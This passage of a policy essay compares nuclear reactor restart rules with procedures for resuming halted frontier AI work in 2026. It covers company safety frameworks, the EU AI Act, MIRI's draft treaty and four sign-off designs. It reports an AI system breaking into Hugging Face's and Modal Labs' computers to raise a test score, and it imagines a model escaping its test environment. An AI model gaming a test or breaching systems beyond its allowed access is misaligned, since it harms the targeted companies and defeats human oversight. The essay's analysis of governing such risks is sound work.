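The other halts so far have been voluntary. In the summer of 2026 an AI system broke into the computers of two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic announced a temporary slowdown around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) this was a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

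Anthropic went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

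In its announcement, Anthropic says it now requires "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had met, but not how it will measure whether it has reached that standard by January. The wording "at least six weeks" would let Anthropic wait longer if security were still poor then, but nothing would require it to.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This second halt has no set end date, and Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough.

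In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause. The group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead but make little difference to the field when its rivals can keep training.

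Outsiders may soon be better able to check such claims. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. On 29 September, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord that recommends similar steps. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Embedded evaluators could see whether a company had improved its security during a halt, but access alone would not let them stop it from resuming.

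### What the companies' own rules provide

Each of the three leading American developers publishes a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. The versions they issued in 2025 all left the decision inside the company:

| Framework | Who decides | Who advises or oversees | What the company undertook to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | internal and outside experts; the board and a trust that elects some directors | summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards |
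| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | company leadership | an internal safety advisory group; a committee of the board | test results when it releases a model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | a corporate governance body | internal safety specialists | information to governments about serious unmitigated risks |

None of the three had a separate procedure for resuming after a halt. Work would restart once the same people who approve new models judged the safeguards adequate. One advantage is that a company's engineers know the model better than anyone outside. But the people deciding are also responsible for the company's revenue, as TEPCO's executives were, and they needed no outside approval.

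The companies can also rewrite these frameworks whenever they like, and all three have done so more than once. The NRC also loosened its conditions for TMI-1 partway through the case, but opponents could challenge that change in court.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that Lutnick had to improvise. Under article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls this a "request", but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

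The act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The experts and the panel only advise the Commission, which decides whether to restrict a model. Any restriction applies only in the European market, so a company could keep training the model or selling it elsewhere.

Article 93 sets no procedure, test or deadline for lifting a restriction. Its closest provision applies before the Commission has requested any measures. At that stage the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It could presumably lift a restriction on similar terms. A company could ask the EU's courts to annul a restriction, whereas the NRC's commissioners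 accepted a duty to lift theirs once the reasons for it had gone.

### Which sign-offs exist

| Halt | Technical sign-off | Political sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, June 2026 | partial: CAISI and the NSA tested the repairs but published no finding | yes, by a cabinet secretary acting for the president |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | government reviews, unpublished | yes, informally |
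| Anthropic's delay and release pause | the company's own judgment only | none |
| A restriction under the EU's AI Act | available, but not required to end the restriction | the Commission decides, with no separate vote |

The June 2026 case comes closest to having both a technical and a political judgment. The technical review was more than a formality, because CAISI and the NSA sent Anthropic back to do more work. But CAISI is part of the department Lutnick runs, and both judgments came from inside one administration, in private letters. The NRC and the NRA are independent and publish their findings, so readers can tell the engineers' judgment from the politicians'.

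The political approval was also narrow. Trump is an elected president, so his administration's agreement counts as political sign-off in the sense used for reactors. But unlike local consent in Japan, it gave no separate say to the people most exposed to the risk. Nobody consulted Congress before the halt or the release, and foreign governments whose companies lost access had no vote on either. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI.

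## Whether split sign-off suits resuming frontier AI work

In 2026 the US government and the AI companies mostly halted work before settling the terms for resuming it. Others have tried to write such terms in advance, and some chose the same two conditions as a Japanese reactor restart: expert judgment and public consent.

### Who would judge each condition?

The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the prohibition should stay in place until there is both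 broad scientific agreement that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

The Statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or the public has consented. Scientific consensus is a stricter test than nuclear regulators have had to pass. The NRC's commissioners voted four to one to let TMI-1 restart. A scientific field has no comparable procedure for settling disagreements, so a few prominent dissenters might be enough to keep a prohibition in place.

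Public buy-in is just as hard to define. The institute published a US poll in which 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the 95% includes people who had no opinion or wanted regulated development. News reports misread Niigata's survey in a similar way. If a government planned to lift a prohibition because of a poll, it would have to choose the question and the required majority beforehand.

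The poll also suggests that the two conditions overlap. Most respondents tied their view to what scientists conclude, so a scientific consensus might bring much of the public with it. Public buy-in would then be easier to get but a weaker check, as when a prefecture consents by adopting the regulator's findings.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description covers only the scientific condition. Under the Statement's wording, an unwilling public could keep the prohibition in force even after scientists agreed that the technology was safe.

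A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, is much more specific about who decides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from some of the same arms-control treaties.

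Under MIRI's draft, a technical body proposes changes to the limits, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto them. The Council's own decisions need both governments to agree, and if they can't, nothing changes. Scher and colleagues suggest the halt might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project.

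These are suggestions in the accompanying paper. Under the draft's amendment article, the two governments could relax the ban whenever they agreed, without any finding from the technical body. They also appoint its head and can recall that person at any time, whereas the NRA's commissioners have fixed terms. The draft therefore has a strong political sign-off and a weak technical one. Other countries have little part in the political sign-off, since they may recommend amendments but the Council need not adopt them. Tottori was in a similar position at Shimane, where it was exposed to the risk and could comment on the restart but not refuse it.

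OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that AI companies agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

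The company also writes that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold could become a real hold point. But this duty adds little to the companies' existing frameworks until somebody outside the company judges the demonstration.

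| Proposal | Who judges safety | Who accepts the remaining risk | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | scientists, by no stated procedure | the public, by no stated procedure | the prohibition stays |
| MIRI's draft treaty | a technical body, which the Council can overrule | the US and Chinese governments, each with a veto | the ban stays |
| OpenAI's proposal | not stated | "society", by no stated procedure | not stated |

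### Why ask twice?

People who roughly agree about the size of AI's risks still disagree about whether to continue developing it. According to Scher and colleagues, Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. They call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be undesirable because authoritarian states might build it first and its benefits are so large. He also argues that careful developers can make the risks very small, so part of the dispute is factual. But better measurements would not settle how much danger is worth accepting for cures to diseases, or who is entitled to accept it for everyone else.

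OpenAI's leaders write that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Even if an expert body found that such a system does what its developers intend, people could still reasonably refuse to live with it.

A second body might also catch bad decisions by a first that was mistaken or captured by industry. Capture is a serious worry in AI because so few people know the technology well. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A regulator would have to hire from that group or depend on it for information. Legislators have different loyalties, which helps against capture, but they would mostly read the same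 test results from the companies and might miss whatever the regulator missed.

The simpler argument for split sign-off is legitimacy. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". If officials had to vote on resuming the work, people could question them and remove them from office. Japan's experience supports this argument only in principle, since nobody has shown that a governor's consent made residents trust a reactor more.

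The strength of the case for split sign-off depends on what work is about to resume. Requiring a second approval also blocks some safe projects. That is worth accepting if the danger is losing control of a superintelligence, but not if a company has only repaired a faulty filter on a model no more dangerous than competing models.

### A risk without neighbours

Officials can ask the people living within a set distance of a reactor whether it should restart, but a dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere. A signatory of the Statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone would share superintelligence's risks but not its benefits. Tottori made the same complaint on a much smaller scale. No existing body could hold a global vote on resuming frontier AI work.

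The best reply is that reactors never had a natural electorate either. In Japan, companies and local politicians bargained over who counted as local, and the courts have since heard from people who live far outside those boundaries. A national parliament would be imperfect for AI because foreigners get no say, but it represents far more of the people at risk than a company's board does. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Governments could plausibly negotiate a general rule like that, but they could not reconvene for every model a company wants to switch back on.

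### Switching a model back on and training a new one

When the commissioners lifted the TMI-1 order, they gave the company back the authority it had held over the same reactor in 1979. An AI company that returns a withdrawn model to its customers is in much the same position. This was the situation in the June 2026 case, and testers could try the repaired safeguards on the model itself.

A company that resumes training will build a model that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues write that the field lacks reliable ways to predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so an approval to train depends on a forecast. They also argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well.

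Japanese companies made large changes to their reactors before restarting them, and the NRA approved the design, the construction and the finished plant separately. A regulator could divide AI work in the same way, with separate permissions to train a model, use it inside the company and release it. Each permission would cover only what people knew by then. Training would still carry risk, since a model could escape or a thief could copy it before the company had finished testing it.

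### Can anyone certify that a model is safe?

By 2013 the NRA could tell a power company how many hours its batteries had to last. AI regulators have no comparable standard for most dangers. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. An honest expert body required to find "reasonable assurance" about such a system might never be able to sign off on it.

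Some halts can be lifted on a narrower finding. Testers can measure whether a filter blocks a known jailbreak, and can check a company's security by trying to steal its model. Regulators can also begin before their tests are mature. The NRC had no standard for judging a company's character when it considered the question at Three Mile Island, and the NRA wrote its first rulebook in under ten months, though both agencies then had to defend what they had done.

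For the most capable systems, weak tests make a political decision more necessary but harder to make well. If experts can't say whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a thousand, the decision is mostly about how much uncertainty to accept, and engineers have no special claim to make it. But legislators would have no reliable estimate of the risk either. They would need the experts to tell them plainly what the tests had failed to rule out, as Shunichi Tanaka did when he said that compliance with the NRA's standards did not mean a reactor was safe.

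### Six years, and competitors who keep going

The TMI-1 shutdown order lasted nearly six years. Anthropic's chief writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. AI progress may still be accelerating. Burnham read MPs a passage from the AI Security Institute's letter that mentions evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

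A safety rule that limits computing power could quickly go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train at the start of a six-year halt would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ at the end, a 729-fold (3⁶) reduction. After a little more than four years, it would already take less than the 10²² at which the draft treaty starts to monitor training. This is why they want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

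If everyone really stopped, research included, no new generations of models would appear in six years, and the only loss would be the benefits of newer AI. But competitors may carry on. AI companies race each other, whereas a power company gains little technical advantage from another's idle reactor. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. OpenAI says that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost".

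These figures strongly support halting together and setting deadlines, but they are a weaker argument against a second sign-off. Political consent need not take years. Kagoshima agreed to the Sendai restart in 58 days, and MIRI's draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to explain itself. It is also proper for politicians to weigh competition. If the same body judges both safety and the national interest, pressure to keep up can distort the safety finding without anyone saying so, which was the problem with the ministers' decision on Ohi in 2012. If experts report on safety alone, a legislature can still decide that falling behind would be worse, but it has to say so and take responsibility.

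### Evidence the public cannot see

A reactor's neighbours could read most of the evidence about its pumps and tubes, but an AI company that publishes exactly how hackers got past its safeguards helps other hackers do the same. Governments will also want to hide what their intelligence agencies know about foreign users. In MIRI's draft, inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, and the head of the technical body decides whether the public should learn more.

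Voters can't meaningfully consent to a risk that officials won't describe, but much of what they need to know can be disclosed safely. A regulator could publish the kind of failure it found, how many tests it ran, what it could not test and what share of the tests the repaired model passed, while keeping the attack secret. A small committee of legislators could see the rest in private and tell their colleagues whether the published account was fair.

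Secrecy would still prevent outsiders from questioning the evidence. Opponents of TMI-1 improved the restart conditions by questioning witnesses. Secrecy can also keep facts from the decision-makers, as it did after Three Mile Island, when the court withheld the grand jury's evidence on the leak tests from the NRC. An AI expert body would need at least a legal right to see everything the company and the intelligence agencies have.

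### Politicians who want to go ahead

Japan's national governments have mostly pressed for reactor restarts since 2012, although the case for a political sign-off usually assumes that politicians will be more cautious than the experts. The American government took a similar position on AI in late 2026. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", and that the White House was wary of anything that might make American companies lose ground to their Asian competitors. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the terms of the White House accord with six AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

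Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord provides for internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The audits and board scrutiny are technical and corporate checks that would not give legislators or voters a say.

If resuming requires both political and expert approval, politicians who favour it don't make the system more dangerous, because the experts can still refuse. Politicians do harm when they can overrule the experts, as MIRI's Council could, or pressure them, which is easier when the testing body belongs to a minister's own department, as it does in America. So an independent technical body has to come first. Without one, adding a political signature may only make a hasty decision look as if it had been checked twice. An administration can also be eager to halt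 one company and let the others continue, as the June 2026 case suggests. Published reasons are the main protection against that.

### One halt, four designs

In a hypothetical case, an American company's newest model escapes its test environment in January and breaks into another firm's computers. The government orders the company to switch off the model and stop training its successor. By March engineers have repaired the test environment, and outside testers agree that it can now contain the existing model. Nobody can promise that it will contain the successor, which will be more capable. A foreign competitor is six months behind and still training. The company asks to switch the existing model back on and resume training the successor. The dates that follow are guesses, used only to compare the designs.

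#### One expert body that hears the public

This follows the American procedure for restarting reactors. In February the experts publish their concerns and a list of repairs, as the NRC did within six weeks of closing TMI-1. In April they hold hearings where security researchers, campaign groups and the firm that the AI model attacked can question the company's engineers. In May they rule on both requests and give their reasons, and opponents can appeal.

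The procedure suits the old model well, because the main question is whether a repair works. It suits the successor less well, because the experts have to decide how much uncertainty everyone should live with, and citizens can influence them only by offering evidence about safety. At TMI-1, for example, the commissioners could acknowledge a referendum against the restart but could not act on it.

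If the experts never decide, the halt continues. The NRC accepted a duty to lift its order once it had resolved its concerns, but it had no deadline for resolving them. A statute could require a decision within 90 days and let the company ask a court to enforce the deadline. The court should be able to order the experts to decide, but not to order the restart, because that would replace the experts' judgment with its own.

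#### Experts first, then a political vote

The experts again report in May, but they now say only how well the repair works and what they could not rule out. The national legislature then votes, and its members can consider the foreign competitor, the benefits of the successor and their voters' fears, all of which the experts had to leave aside. A vote on the old model would add little, since legislators can't test the repair any better than the experts can.

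The most likely failure is that the vote never happens. Legislators who expect to be blamed whichever way they vote can postpone the decision, as Niigata's governors did. By July the competitor has caught up, and the company still has no decision to appeal.

A deadline of 60 days would help, but the law must also specify what happens if it passes without a vote. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the company's allies only have to delay the vote, but if it counts as refusal, a few leaders can block a restart without defending their reasons. MIRI's draft uses both rules. The ban stays in place when the two governments can't agree, but an emergency tightening by the technical body lapses after 30 days unless they approve it. For the successor, a missed deadline should count as refusal, because a wrong approval may be impossible to reverse. The law should also bring the question to a recorded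 vote automatically, so that members can't refuse by doing nothing.

#### Elected bodies set the acceptable risk beforehand

In this design the political decision comes before any halt. Suppose the legislature has already ruled that a company may run a model only if its safeguards stop at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to escape. After a halt, the experts test the old model against that figure and can let it return in April without another vote. OpenAI's proposal is similar in that society decides how far AI may go and companies demonstrate safeguards at each threshold.

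The figure is hard to apply. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. If the attempts are all variations of one trick, 3,000 without a failure is much weaker evidence. Legislators would also have to know how often the model will try to get past the safeguards, since at one failure in 1,000, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 failures. And no one can test a successor before it exists, so the law would need a separate rule for permission to train.

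A rule written in advance can also fail to cover a hazard discovered later. Nobody drafting restart conditions for TMI-1 in August 1979 could have listed the tube corrosion. The experts would need the power to keep a halt in place because of an unforeseen hazard and to refer the new question back to the legislature.

Inaction matters most at the first step, when the legislature must set a level. If it never does, the experts have nothing to apply, so they must either keep every halted model off or choose a level themselves, which would make this the same as the design with a single expert body. If the legislature sets a level but the experts never report, the company needs the same court-enforced deadline as before.

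#### Staged resumption with hold points

In the last design, the company gets permission in stages. In March its own staff may use the old model under close monitoring. Selected customers get access in April and the public in May. The company may then train the successor with a tenth of the planned computing power, but must stop while outsiders test the result. It may finish the training only if they are satisfied.

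James Asselstine wanted TMI-1 to start at low power because a staged restart produces evidence that a hearing can't. But each stage has to last long enough to produce useful evidence. In June 2026, selected organisations got Anthropic's model back only five days before the public did. Under a newer rule, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait also ends automatically, whether or not anyone has found a problem, while a real hold point would require the company to pass a test that it could fail.

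The deeper weakness of split sign-off is that a partly trained model may not show how the finished one will behave. A model could also become dangerous during a stage thought to be safe, much as the Union of Concerned Scientists feared an accident at TMI-1 even at 25% power.

If a signatory never answers, work stays at the last stage it passed. Silence does the least harm in this case, because the company still earns money from the old model and customers can still use it. But the signatory is also under less pressure to reply, so a temporary stage could last for years.

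| Design | Earliest return of the old model | Who accepts the successor's remaining risk | If a signatory never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert body | May | the experts | the halt continues until a court orders a decision |
| Experts, then a vote | after May | the legislature, case by case | everything waits, unless the law sets a default |
| Acceptable risk set beforehand | April | the legislature, in advance | no standard to apply, or no finding |
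| Hold points | March, for staff only | whoever signs at each stage | work stays at the last stage passed |

One expert body with a deadline is enough for the old model in this example, because the danger is known, testers can check the repair, and a vote would mostly add delay. Elected politicians have a much stronger claim to a say over the successor, because the experts can't tell them how large the risk is and everyone would bear it. It would be best for politicians to set in law, before any halt, how much computing power each stage may use and what a model must not be able to do. They would then vote again only if the experts reported a danger the law had not foreseen or a company wanted to go beyond the last stage.

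This arrangement depends on a legislature acting early, and Amodei's complaint about Congress gives little reason to expect that. If the legislature hasn't acted by the next halt, the safer fallback is to let the experts release repaired models but keep new training paused until the legislature votes. Because competitors would still be training, that pause might protect the public for only a few months, and the government would have to use that time to try to get other countries to stop too.
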